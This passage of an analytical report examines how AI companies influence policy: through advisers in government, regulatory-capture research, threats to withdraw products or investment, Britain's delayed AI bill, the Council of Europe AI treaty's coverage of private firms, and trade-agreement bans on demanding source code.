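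This could affect an AI treaty, though none of it was a campaign for or against one. The Senate votes on treaties, and both chambers pass the laws and budgets that carry out agreements. The fight over state laws also affects what American negotiators can offer. If Congress replaced state rules with a national standard that contained real duties, negotiators could offer that standard abroad and expect companies to follow it across the country. If Congress cancelled the state rules and put little in their place, negotiators would have fewer existing laws to build on and would have to ask for new duties from a legislature that had just declined to impose them.

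The unspent money may also have had some influence, as the threat of a campaign alone does in Buzard's model. A member of Congress who saw what happened to Bores might avoid AI bills even if no super PAC spent money in her district. After November, she would also have seen several of the industry's favoured candidates lose. Nobody has published evidence that seeing either outcome changed a member's vote.

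### Posts inside government and seats at summits

An adviser inside government can influence a policy before lobbyists have a draft to work on. In January 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. He argued for scrapping a Biden-era rule that limited exports of AI chips to most countries, and the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would do so. He also promoted chip sales to the Gulf states. Both positions directly concerned what the United States could offer other governments.

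The New York Times reported in November 2025 that Sacks still had stakes in at least 449 companies with ties to AI, either personally or through his firm, Craft Ventures. White House ethics waivers had allowed him to work on AI policy on the grounds that his remaining holdings were too small to affect his service. A spokeswoman for Sacks denied that he had a conflict of interest and said he had followed the rules. The holdings gave him a possible motive, but they don't show whether he would have advised differently without them. Trump presumably chose him partly because the two already agreed.

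The same difficulty arises with Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, who was previously an executive at Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. In September 2025, Kratsios told the UN that the United States rejected global AI governance, a position much of the industry could accept. But Trump had taken the United States out of the Paris climate agreement in his first term, long before AI companies had much to say about treaties, so the government might well have taken this position on its own.

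In March 2026 Trump named members of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which Sacks and Kratsios chaired. They included Jensen Huang of Nvidia (who also had direct access to the president), Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Larry Ellison of Oracle and Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google. Marc Andreessen, whose firm helped fund Leading the Future, also got a seat. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were not among them. Chipmakers and cloud providers were therefore better represented than those two developers, which own very little hardware. This could matter if the council ever advised on limits to computing power, though it has no power to approve an agreement.

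In Britain, Matt Clifford, an investor in start-ups, wrote the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025 and advised the prime minister on AI until that summer. He had earlier helped to prepare the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park as the representative of the previous prime minister, Rishi Sunak. Sunak became a paid adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic in October 2025. The committee that then vetted former ministers' jobs warned that people could see the Anthropic post as giving the company unfair access and influence. Its conditions barred him from lobbying the British government, and Sunak said that he would not advise on UK policy and would give his pay to charity. As the summit's former host, he would still know many of the foreign officials who attended.

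The EU's AI Act sets up a scientific panel, whose members must be independent of AI providers, and an advisory forum, which reserves places for industry alongside civil society and academics. These rules don't cover officials who leave for a company. Wei and colleagues report that Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, joined the French developer Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the AI Act that would have exempted the company from requirements. They also report that the top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a public policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's forums on AI. The hire may have contributed to this, but a company of Microsoft's size might have had two seats anyway.

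Company heads can also meet foreign leaders without holding any post. At the G7 lunch in Évian, the executives could make the same case to several governments at once. Journalists can name the guests, but it is much harder to establish what each leader concluded from the conversation, because a lunch doesn't produce a draft to compare with the final communiqué.

### Research on influence over AI policy

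Researchers have tried to study these channels more systematically, using interviews, news reports and official consultations.

Wei and colleagues count a policy outcome as regulatory capture only if it both goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. In January and February 2024, they held 17 interviews with experts from government, research and civil society, most of them American. They did not approach anyone then working for a company developing general-purpose AI models. The interviewer showed the experts a table of possible mechanisms and asked which mattered most in AI policy.

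| Mechanism | Interviews that named it as important, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy: lobbying, private meetings, hearings and the like | 13 |
| Influence over academics | 10 |
| Managing information: withholding it or sharing it selectively | 9 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |
| Private threats | 0 |

The low figure for donations is probably out of date, since the interviews took place more than a year before Leading the Future existed. The high figure for agenda-setting matters for diplomacy because, according to interviewees, companies regularly argued that the United States must avoid regulating AI to win an arms race with China. An official who believes this will see less to gain from limits on American developers. The argument is weaker against an agreement that would also bind Chinese developers, if each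 side could check that the other was complying.

Most interviewees did not think that industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI. Those who worried about capture mostly feared weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors. The sample was small and not random, and a printed table of mechanisms may have suggested answers to interviewees. The counts measure how many experts considered a mechanism important, not how often it worked. The study also deliberately left out cases where companies improved a policy.

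*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) uses news coverage instead. It lists 27 mechanisms, including lobbying, political contributions, sponsoring research and disregarding existing laws, and looks for them in 100 articles. Of these, 25 came from a pool collected by experts who were already following the subject, and 75 were Reuters stories from the periods around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France between late 2023 and early 2025. The team found 249 instances of the mechanisms, with at least one in 89 of the articles.

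The results depended heavily on how the articles were chosen. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles experts chose but only 3% of the Reuters ones, and moves between government and industry appeared in 24% and 5%, respectively. Of the ten such moves, six were American, three British and one French, and in four the official still had a stake in a company while in office. These percentages can't be used to estimate how common lobbying is, because reporters at summits write about what happens in public.

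The labels also required a good deal of judgement. Two people read each article separately, and they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100. For 35 articles they had no mechanism in common. The final 249 labels are the ones they agreed on after discussing their differences.

A more basic problem is that the label "government adopting industry framing" does not establish cause and effect. It covers both a minister who got the idea that regulation harms competitiveness from a company and one who had believed it for years. Birhane and colleagues say that their results cannot show whether the mechanisms changed any regulation. The study is more useful as a list of mechanisms to look for in a particular negotiation, together with the arguments that tend to accompany them. The most common argument was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16% of the articles, followed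 by complaints about red tape at 15%.

A third study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), looks at what companies write to regulators. US agencies usually invite public comments when they plan a rule or want information. The researchers collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests from ten federal agencies. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked its accuracy against documents they had labelled by hand.

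Businesses cited fewer sources in their comments to regulators than most other commenters did. In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. Trade associations, which often speak for the same businesses, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual firms, so some companies may be leaving the detailed legal argument to their associations.

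Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone offer little support for the idea that industry controls regulators through an information advantage. This is consistent with what Wei's interviewees said. In nine interviews, they described companies managing information, usually by withholding it. A company that withholds its best data would also submit a comment with few citations, and it could still present the data in a private meeting. A comment with few citations can still be informative, because an engineer's account of how a system works may have no published source.

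About half of the business comments cited the company's own work, a share not reliably different from that of other kinds of organisation. Just 38 commenters accounted for 55% of self-citation, including 13 civil society groups, ten businesses and nine universities. Businesses stood out in how much of their self-cited research had not been peer reviewed, at 64% compared with 38.5% for universities.

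The study doesn't measure what regulators did with this evidence, and earlier research on other federal rules is mixed. Tran and colleagues cite work finding that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules, but also a study of 854 rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Many of the AI proposals and requests in their own sample have not yet led to a regulation, so there is no final text to compare with what the companies asked for.

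## Threats to leave, to withhold products and to move investment

Companies can move an office, keep a product off the market or build a data centre elsewhere, which gives them structural power over a government that wants their jobs and technology. Grossman and Helpman's model does not include this power, because companies in it cannot leave the country that regulates them.

### Why nobody has to make the threat

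The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that business is not just one interest group among equals. In a market economy, executives decide where to invest and how many people to hire, but voters punish politicians when jobs disappear. Politicians therefore try to keep executives confident, even if no executive has asked for anything.

Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) helps explain how a company's ability to leave affects its lobbying. An unhappy customer can stop buying (exit) or complain (voice). Customers who can leave easily may not bother to complain, but if they do, the seller has more reason to listen because it could lose them. Lobbying is a company's form of voice, so two companies that spend the same amount on it can have very different influence if only one of them could leave.

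Critics replied that structural power was hard to find in actual decisions. Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson argued that fear of lost investment can rule out some policies but doesn't determine which of the others a government chooses. Culpepper and Reinke, in *Structural Power and Bank Bailouts*, answered that companies can also use structural power deliberately, as a bargaining position. They tested this on the bank rescues of 2008. American banks had a stronger lobby than British banks and gave far more to politicians, so if lobbying and donations had decided the terms of the rescues, American banks should have got the better deal.

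During the 2008 financial crisis, the US Treasury made every major bank take state capital, including healthy banks that didn't want the government as a shareholder. The British government planned to do the same, but one large bank refused and blocked the plan, so the state ended up with shares only in the weakest banks. That bank earned most of its revenue abroad, so British regulators could do little to its future income. The healthy American banks earned too much of their revenue in the United States to defy American regulators.

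By this reasoning, an American AI developer should have more structural power in London than in Washington, because it could survive losing its British sales. Governments also depend on AI companies for the technology itself. *AI’s Political Impact*, a chapter of the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, argues that a firm's withdrawal is credible "even without explicit threats" because switching to another supplier is expensive.

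### What leaving costs the company

A threat is believable if the company would be better off carrying it out than obeying the rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule costs €30 million a year to follow. A company whose product would otherwise earn €100 million a year in that market still makes €70 million by staying, so officials can dismiss a threat to leave. If the product is new and would earn only €10 million a year, the company would lose €20 million a year by launching it there, so it would stay away.

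Delay can make sense even for the profitable product. Holding it back for six months costs the company €35 million, half of the product's annual profit of €70 million. If the government then drops the rule, the company saves €30 million a year and recovers its loss in 14 months. But the company would have to think the government is likely to give way, since otherwise it loses the money for nothing.

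| Action | Cost to the company | What the company escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Moving its headquarters | High: disruption, and staff who won't move | Local taxes and company law, but usually not rules on products sold there |
| Withdrawing an established product | High in a large market: lost revenue, and customers who may not come back | Rules on selling the product |
| Delaying a new product | Low: some months of sales | The same rules, while the delay lasts |
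| Redirecting a data centre before construction | Low: planning work and perhaps a grid connection | Local energy prices and planning rules, but not rules on selling models |
| Abandoning a finished data centre | Very high: most of the building cost | The same |

The actions a company can take easily are also the hardest to interpret. A company may delay a product to put pressure on a regulator, or because its lawyers need more time.

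### Altman's remark and the products held back from Europe

On 24 May 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company could "cease operating" in the EU if it could not comply (Perrigo, 2023, *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Altman Warns*). IT Pro's *Sam Altman reverses threat to ‘leave Europe’ over AI regulations* gives a fuller, milder version of his remarks, in which he said that OpenAI would try to comply but that there were "technical limits to what's possible". Two days later he wrote that the company "of course" had no plans to leave (DW, 2023, *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation*).

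Few people believed this threat to withdraw an established product from a very large market. Kim van Sparrentak, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the law, said that legislators would not let American companies blackmail them. The Decoder's *AI overregulation OpenAI CEO Sam Altman sees EU exit an option* (2023) commented that OpenAI had never planned to hand more than 500 million customers to Google.

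In June the Parliament adopted a negotiating position that still put duties on the makers of large models. The final Act did not classify those models as high-risk in themselves, an outcome OpenAI had already argued for in a paper it sent to EU officials in 2022. If OpenAI influenced that decision, ordinary lobbying is a more likely explanation than Altman's remark, which he took back within two days.

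Companies have more often held back new products, which costs them less.

Google left the EU out when it opened its Bard chatbot to 180 countries and territories in May 2023. Ireland's data protection regulator said Google had not given it enough information. Bard arrived in the EU that July, after Google told users more about how it handled their data and gave them more control over it. The delay helped the regulator in this case because Google wanted to launch.

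In June 2024 Apple said it would keep its Apple Intelligence features off European iPhones that year, blaming the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires large platforms to work with rivals' products. The European Commission didn't suspend the law, and in March 2025 it gave Apple detailed instructions for opening up its devices. The AI features reached European iPhones at about the same time, roughly five months after their American launch. The same update added French, German, Italian and Spanish, so the law may not have caused all of the delay. Apple continued to withhold a few other features and to campaign against the Act.

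Meta's case most resembles a bargaining move. In July 2024 it said it would not release its next models for images and text in the EU because the regulatory environment there was too unpredictable. The main dispute was over training AI on Europeans' public posts. In September it organised an open letter, which several large European companies also signed, asking for quick and clear decisions that would let developers use European data. *Capital Strikes as a Corporate Political Strategy*, a study of business power under President Obama, uses "capital strike" to mean companies holding back investment while demanding a change of policy. Meta similarly made demands while holding something back, though it held back a product rather than investment.

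Meta got some of what it wanted. In May 2025 the Irish regulator let it train on public posts after it had added safeguards, and that November the Commission proposed stating in data protection law that AI training can be a legitimate reason to process personal data. It is hard to attribute these decisions to Meta's withholding of models, because European companies had asked for the same thing and Mario Draghi's 2024 competitiveness report for the Commission had made similar complaints about the data rules. Meta had also brought its AI assistant to Europe in March 2025, before either decision.

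### Talk of leaving California

A company can't escape a law on selling AI by relocating. In August 2024 OpenAI warned that a California safety bill, SB 1047, could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, replied that the bill covered any developer doing business in California, wherever its offices were. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the next month. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them, though he also mentioned how many leading AI companies were based in the state. A year later he signed a narrower law requiring large developers to publish their safety plans, and the main developers stayed in California.

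Leaving California would have mattered more in OpenAI's second dispute with the state. In 2025 OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware to accept its conversion into a more conventional company. The Wall Street Journal reported in September that executives had discussed leaving California if the conversion ran into trouble, but OpenAI said it had no plans to leave. When California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, agreed in October not to oppose the conversion, he listed OpenAI's commitment to stay in the state among the concessions he had won. OpenAI could by then bargain with the possibility of leaving, though the public record doesn't show what it got in return for staying.

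### Britain's missing AI bill

The United Kingdom is a good place to look for structural power because it is a medium-sized market that wants foreign investment and uses mostly American models, and its government has been promising an AI law since 2024.

| Date | AI law and diplomacy | Investment and technology agreements |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | The new Labour government says that it will seek rules for the most powerful models, but announces no bill | |
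| January 2025 | | Three companies pledge £14 billion, mostly for data centres, alongside the AI Opportunities Action Plan |
| February 2025 | Britain declines to sign the Paris summit declaration; press reports say ministers have postponed the AI bill | Anthropic signs a memorandum with the government |
| July 2025 | | OpenAI signs a non-binding memorandum |
| September 2025 | | Companies pledge £31 billion during President Trump's state visit; the two governments sign a Technology Prosperity Deal |
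| December 2025 | | Washington suspends work on the deal |
| April 2026 | | OpenAI pauses Stargate UK, a data-centre project |
| May 2026 | The government's new legislative programme contains no AI bill | |
| December 2026 | The business secretary rejects a legal duty to test models before release | |

In July 2024 the government promised to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models, as quoted in Edwards and Bond's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*. Ministers had been expected to go further, but Nover's *From Sunak to Starmer* reports that the bill was dropped from the speech at the last minute for undisclosed reasons. This first delay came well before companies made the pledges in the table, so the pledges can't have caused it, though the hope of attracting them could have. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that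 ministers wanted to align with the Trump administration and worried that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. In June it reported a further delay, this time because ministers wanted a broader bill that also covered copyright.

Pressure from companies explains Britain's refusal to sign the Paris declaration less well. The government said it agreed with much of the text but found that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal adequately with national security. Downing Street denied that it was following the United States, which also refused. The declaration was not binding, so companies had little to gain from the refusal, although UKAI, a British trade body, called it the right decision. France announced €109 billion of AI investment around the same summit and signed, so a government could evidently court investors and support the declaration.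 A wish to stay close to Washington explains Britain's choice at least as well as pressure from companies does.

The September 2025 deal is also hard to read as a reward for leaving AI unregulated. It was a non-binding memorandum that referred to policies favouring innovation but didn't forbid an AI law. Washington suspended work on it three months later, partly because of disputes over Britain's tax on digital services and its food standards.

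Stargate UK shows how little a pledge can commit a company to. The project was part of the £31 billion package, according to BTW Media. OpenAI was to "explore" using up to 8,000 Nvidia processors at first, and perhaps 31,000 later. Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* reports that nobody had applied for planning permission to expand the one site the partners had named. When OpenAI paused the project, it said it would go ahead once conditions "such as regulation and the cost of energy" were right. The regulation was mainly copyright law, as a few weeks before the pause the government had retreated from a plan to let developers train on copyrighted work without permission.

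Bill McCluggage, a former government technology official, told Computer Weekly that the pause might be partly a way to press for clearer support. He also pointed to OpenAI's coming share sale and rising costs. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) similarly linked the pause to spending cuts before the listing. Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, called the regulatory explanation "laughable" because other European countries had similar copyright problems. If OpenAI did mean to apply pressure, it hadn't worked by the Labour Party conference that autumn. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, still cited Britain's copyright position at the conference as an obstacle to training a frontier model in the country.

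Narayan argued against legislating because Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, and copyright law already made training such a model illegal. He would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese quotes a lawyer who thought Narayan was overstating the law. In a letter of 23 September, shortly before the conference, Narayan (2026) had told a parliamentary committee that the government was still considering "the full range of potential interventions".

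The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave the BBC a different reason on 6 December 2026. He said a law would be a problem if Britain "lost access to the frontier models" as a result (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). He also thought Britain would need advanced models to deal with the security risks such models create, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

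The strongest evidence of structural power in the British record is that a minister gave the fear of withdrawal as his reason for rejecting a rule. His argument doesn't depend on any company having made a threat. But the government may have decided on other grounds and used this fear as a convenient public reason. Narayan's explanation at the party conference was that a law was unnecessary.

Constantin cites a Guardian report that officials also feared the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, could lose its early access to American systems if a new regulator were created. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) explains that the institute can't compel companies to share anything and relies on their goodwill.

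That access had already proved fragile, and not only because of the companies. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from the institute until American officials had reviewed them. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). Washington had reversed its request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report cited in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). British ministers who worry about losing access may therefore be worrying about the American government as much as about the companies.

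The British record contains no sign that ministers agreed to drop the bill in exchange for investment. It does show that ministers anticipated what companies might do, first about investment and later about access to models. It is unclear how much this mattered compared with relations with Washington and the argument over copyright.

### What governments can do in return

A government's best protection against such threats is the size of its market. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. A company that refused those terms would lose its British customers to competitors. The argument is stronger for the EU, whose market is several times larger, and weaker for a small country where companies earn little revenue.

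A company can withdraw a product more easily than it can move a data centre. *AI's Political Impact* describes the "obsolescing bargain", in which a government offers tax breaks to attract a data centre and can demand better terms once the company has paid for it. Companies know this, so they make shorter commitments or ask for guarantees. India has promised foreign cloud providers and data-centre operators a tax holiday until 2047. The chapter argues that investors worry less about regulation than about sudden changes in the rules, so a strict but stable law might deter less investment than years of uncertainty about whether there will be one.

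Shortages of electricity and skilled staff limit where a company can move. A company that gives up a site with a grid connection may wait years for another. Many of the researchers at Google DeepMind's London headquarters would probably rather change employer than country. These shortages gave Britain little leverage over OpenAI, which had about 100 British staff in mid-2025 and found the country's electricity too expensive.

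Governments are also large customers, and they can make safety testing a condition of a public contract. This doesn't require a new law, but it binds only companies that want the work. A government also has less leverage as a customer once its own services depend on one supplier. Export rules are stronger, but mainly for the United States, which used them in June 2026 to stop sales of Anthropic's Fable 5. Companies have arguments against these rules too. Chipmakers, for example, argue that Chinese suppliers would replace them.

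Britain has sought more legal power over AI companies even while its ministers argue against a testing law. In October 2026 the government proposed a clause in its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). Such a power is useful against a foreign company only if the company wants to keep doing business in Britain.

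International agreement weakens threats to leave, because a company gains nothing by moving to a country with the same rule. Reynolds's claim that no single country could pass an AI law is also an argument for a treaty. Business Quarter reports that the government wants to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to agree common safeguards, including independent verification. The United States would have to take part, since most frontier developers are based there and Britain would otherwise still fear losing access to their products. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has reserved the right to introduce protections before the talks finish, but foreign negotiators have little reason to expect him to do so while his business secretary is saying that acting alone would do Britain too much harm.

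## Company demands in treaties and trade agreements

A company that dislikes AI rules can ask its government to exempt companies from an international treaty or to limit foreign regulators through a trade agreement. American technology companies and their associations have asked for both. Dates matter in both cases, because a government may have already held the same position before the company asked.

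### Who the first AI treaty would cover

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the first binding international treaty on AI. It requires governments to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, for example by assessing risks and letting people challenge decisions about them that an AI system helped make. A committee of the Council's 46 member states, including Britain, negotiated it between 2022 and 2024. The European Commission spoke for the EU, and the United States, Canada and Japan took part as observers without a vote.

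The Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applied to AI systems "regardless of whether these activities are undertaken by public or private actors". It would have covered both a company selling software that sorts job applications and a police force using facial recognition.

The Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the Zero Draft [Framework] Convention* (2022) records some of the first reactions to the draft. Japan called the scope unclear and too broad. Microsoft supported the draft's general direction and its aim of narrowing the gap between the rules for public bodies and those for companies, but asked for technical changes. It wanted the treaty to borrow from the definition of AI used by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and to divide duties between the firm that develops a system and the one that deploys it. It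 also wanted to keep the extra duties on public bodies from applying to minor features of email and spreadsheet software.

The text began to soften within months. The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), dated 6 January, still covered private actors but gave public authorities a chapter of their own. Its chapter on goods and services mostly asked governments to make sure companies obeyed human rights duties already in domestic or international law. By July, the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) had a scope article that mentioned neither public nor private actors.

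The United States had wanted to limit the treaty to public bodies from the start. By June 2023, according to press reports, it had turned this into a proposal for an opt-in, under which the treaty would bind governments and contractors acting for them, and each country could choose whether to add other companies. Britain, Canada and Japan supported it. The EU preferred an opt-out, under which the treaty would cover companies unless a country declared an exemption. The exemption would apply only to certain obligations and for a limited time, according to the National Law Review's *Heavyweight Fight, Did the US or EU KO the AI Treaty?*

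A country determined to exempt its companies could have done so under either model. Under the opt-in, it could do this by taking no action, whereas an opt-out would have required it to announce that it was excusing them from a human rights treaty and to revisit the decision when the time limits expired.

The dispute peaked at a session in Strasbourg from 23 to 26 January 2024. The United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and Britain threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to private companies, according to *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024), a summary by the law firm Akin. The negotiators agreed on a text in March, and the Council's foreign ministers adopted it on 17 May.

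*Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), a study based on interviews with people involved in the talks, concludes that the opt-in model won. The final wording is slightly stronger than a pure opt-in. Article 3 applies the whole treaty to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For all other private activity, each government must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose, as *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (Council of the EU, 2026) restates it. Each government must also declare whether it will do this by applying the treaty's principles to companies or by taking other measures. It therefore can't ignore companies altogether, but the treaty sets no minimum for those other measures.

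The EU could accept this compromise with little effect at home because its own AI Act would regulate companies in Europe whatever the treaty said. Hoxtell reports that several EU governments, including Germany and France, also cared more about attracting many signatories than about setting precise duties. The Americans had much less room to compromise, or said they did, and the text moved closer to their position. This fits well with Putnam's account of how a small win-set helps a negotiator.

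### Two letters to the secretary of state

On 24 January 2024, the second day of the Strasbourg session, three American technology associations wrote to the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken. They were the Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA), Chamber of Progress and the Developers Alliance. Their letter advised "strongly" against binding standards for private industry in the treaty (SIIA, 2024).

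The associations argued that Congress had held dozens of hearings and was still deciding how to regulate AI, while state legislatures were considering over 170 bills. American companies had already promised the White House that they would submit new systems to outside testing, and a treaty might conflict with those promises. The associations also expected Europeans to discriminate against American companies, pointing out that five of the six companies the EU had singled out under its Digital Markets Act were American.

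Some of the associations' arguments were weak. The Digital Markets Act is an EU law, and the Council of Europe is a separate organisation whose members include non-EU countries such as Britain and Turkey. The associations warned against handing "the regulatory reins to a European body", but a treaty binds only countries that ratify it, and this one left each country to write its own rules. The International Chamber of Commerce had told its members in *Second Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that the choice of regulatory mechanism would very probably stay with individual states. The associations' argument about Congress was better, since a treaty with firm duties for companies would have committed the United States before Congress had reached a decision.

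The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a non-profit that had followed the talks for years, had sent Blinken a letter asking for the opposite. It also sponsored an open letter that January, which hundreds of AI experts signed, according to CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption*. An article making the same case, Tech Policy Press' *Time for an International Treaty on Artificial Intelligence*, noted that the United States had led work on the OECD's AI principles in 2019, and that those principles drew no line between public and private systems. (They were also voluntary, which made them easier to accept.)

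The industry letter was a reply to CAIDP's, according to a Politico item, so the associations were defending existing government policy against people who wanted to change it. SIIA reposted the item as *Tech Industry Coalition Urges Blinken to Resist Private Sector Carveouts*, a headline that gets the associations' position backwards.

| Date | American position | What others asked for |
|---|---|---|
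| September 2022 | Proposes that only states should draft the text | Microsoft comments on the first draft |
| June 2023 | Press reports describe the opt-in proposal | |
| October 2023 | | Seven members of Congress ask Blinken to cover both sectors |
| January 2024 | Threatens not to sign if companies are covered | CAIDP and the industry associations write to Blinken |
| March 2024 | Accepts the final compromise | Civil society groups across Europe ask for equal coverage |

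The associations' letter can't have caused the American position, which was public more than seven months earlier, but it may have made the position harder to abandon. Between January and March the Americans were under pressure to accept the EU's opt-out, and giving in would have meant going against industry's written objection. Nobody has published evidence that the letter affected the final weeks of bargaining, and in any case the government had threatened not to sign.

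Companies might have influenced the policy before the talks began. In a 2021 public consultation, some private-sector respondents warned that rigid rules would hold back innovation, and others suggested that voluntary self-regulation could replace binding measures, according to Hoxtell. American officials could have absorbed this view long before anyone wrote to Blinken. But it was a common view in Washington anyway, and the record doesn't connect it to the instructions American negotiators received.

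### What else explains the American position

Hoxtell's interviewees attributed the US position mainly to the limits on the president's powers. Congress had passed no general law on AI, and President Biden could regulate it only within existing law. His executive order on AI mostly applied to federal agencies. He could tell agencies how to use AI, and Congress had already given the government authority over its contractors, but he had no comparable authority over companies selling AI to other companies. The United States asked for a treaty that covered only agencies and their contractors, which closely matched the limits of existing federal law. Companies writing the demand themselves would have had less reason to include contractors, since contractors are also companies.

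Senate ratification is a less convincing explanation on its own. Lamont (2024), in *The Council of Europe's draft AI Treaty*, found it hard to imagine the Senate approving any major new human rights treaty. If so, removing companies from the text would not have secured the 67 votes, but it could have helped a president join without a Senate vote. American presidents sometimes do this when existing law already lets them carry out an agreement, as President Obama did in 2013 with a treaty on mercury pollution. A treaty limited to government use of AI would have been a better candidate for this than one that also regulated private companies.

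Members of Congress were also divided. In the letter published by the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2023), seven House members asked Blinken to support a treaty covering both sectors. They reminded him that the White House had called companies' voluntary promises "only a first step" towards binding obligations. Three months later, the industry associations cited the same promises as a reason to avoid binding obligations.

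The United States wanted a broader treaty than the EU did on national security. American negotiators argued that it should cover governments' national security uses of AI, partly to stop countries that abuse human rights from joining while exempting their security services. The Commission had no mandate to agree, and the United States gave way. The American delegation evidently had aims of its own that had little to do with protecting companies.

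Companies had little direct part in the drafting. At the American delegation's suggestion, the committee moved the drafting to a closed group of states, which excluded companies and civil society groups. ICC's *Third Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) records that the minutes presented this idea as agreed although no one had formally approved it, and that Britain and the EU then spoke in favour of keeping it. Meta and Microsoft attended the full session in January 2023. They and the other companies there were mainly concerned that the treaty might conflict with the AI Act.

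Hoxtell reports that companies' attendance fell considerably after the July 2023 draft, because American companies expected the treaty to give them no new duties and European ones would have to follow the AI Act anyway. This drop is consistent with companies having no influence, but also with Buzard's model, in which a lobby spends nothing because the negotiators have already given it enough. The final text contains some of what the companies had asked for, including a definition of AI based on the OECD's, but this is weak evidence of their influence because several governments wanted the same definition.

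The case for company influence here is weak, because the associations got most of what they wanted from a government that already had strong reasons to want it. The case for an indirect effect is stronger. If lobbying helped keep Congress from passing an AI law, it also helped keep the president's powers narrow, and those limits shaped what his negotiators could offer in Strasbourg.

### Signatures without ratifications

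The treaty opened for signature on 5 September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU signed that day. By October 2026 it had 21 signatories (20 states and the EU), according to the entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* in the Dutch government's treaty database. Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine signed in 2025, and Albania was the most recent to sign, in June 2026.

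Only the EU has ratified the treaty, which it did on 15 May 2026. The treaty takes effect after five ratifications, including at least three by member states of the Council of Europe. The EU isn't a member state, so at least three of the four ratifications still needed must come from member states.

Three parties have declared how they will treat companies. Norway will apply the treaty's principles to them in full, and the EU will do so through the AI Act. Ukraine has chosen "other appropriate measures". None of the countries that had threatened not to sign because of this question has made a declaration. According to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*, the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of national legislators, regretted the unequal treatment of companies and urged member states to apply the treaty to them in full.

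The Europeans weakened the text partly to win an American signature. The United States signed but has not ratified it, so it is not a party. Such concessions are risky because what gets a foreign negotiator to sign may do nothing to persuade that country's legislature or its next president.

### What a ban on demanding source code does to AI audits

Companies had more success seeking limits on foreign regulators through trade agreements, where officials had a formal channel for hearing from them.

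In late 2014 China drew up rules requiring technology suppliers to its banks to hand over their source code, the text that programmers write to tell a computer what to do. Foreign companies feared that Chinese competitors would get hold of it, and American business groups protested. The Trans-Pacific Partnership, which 12 countries signed in 2016, banned governments from demanding access to the source code of mass-market software as a condition of its sale. President Trump took the United States out of that agreement in 2017, but his first administration put a broader ban into the trade agreement with Mexico and Canada (USMCA), which took effect in 2020. That ban also covers algorithms expressed in the code.

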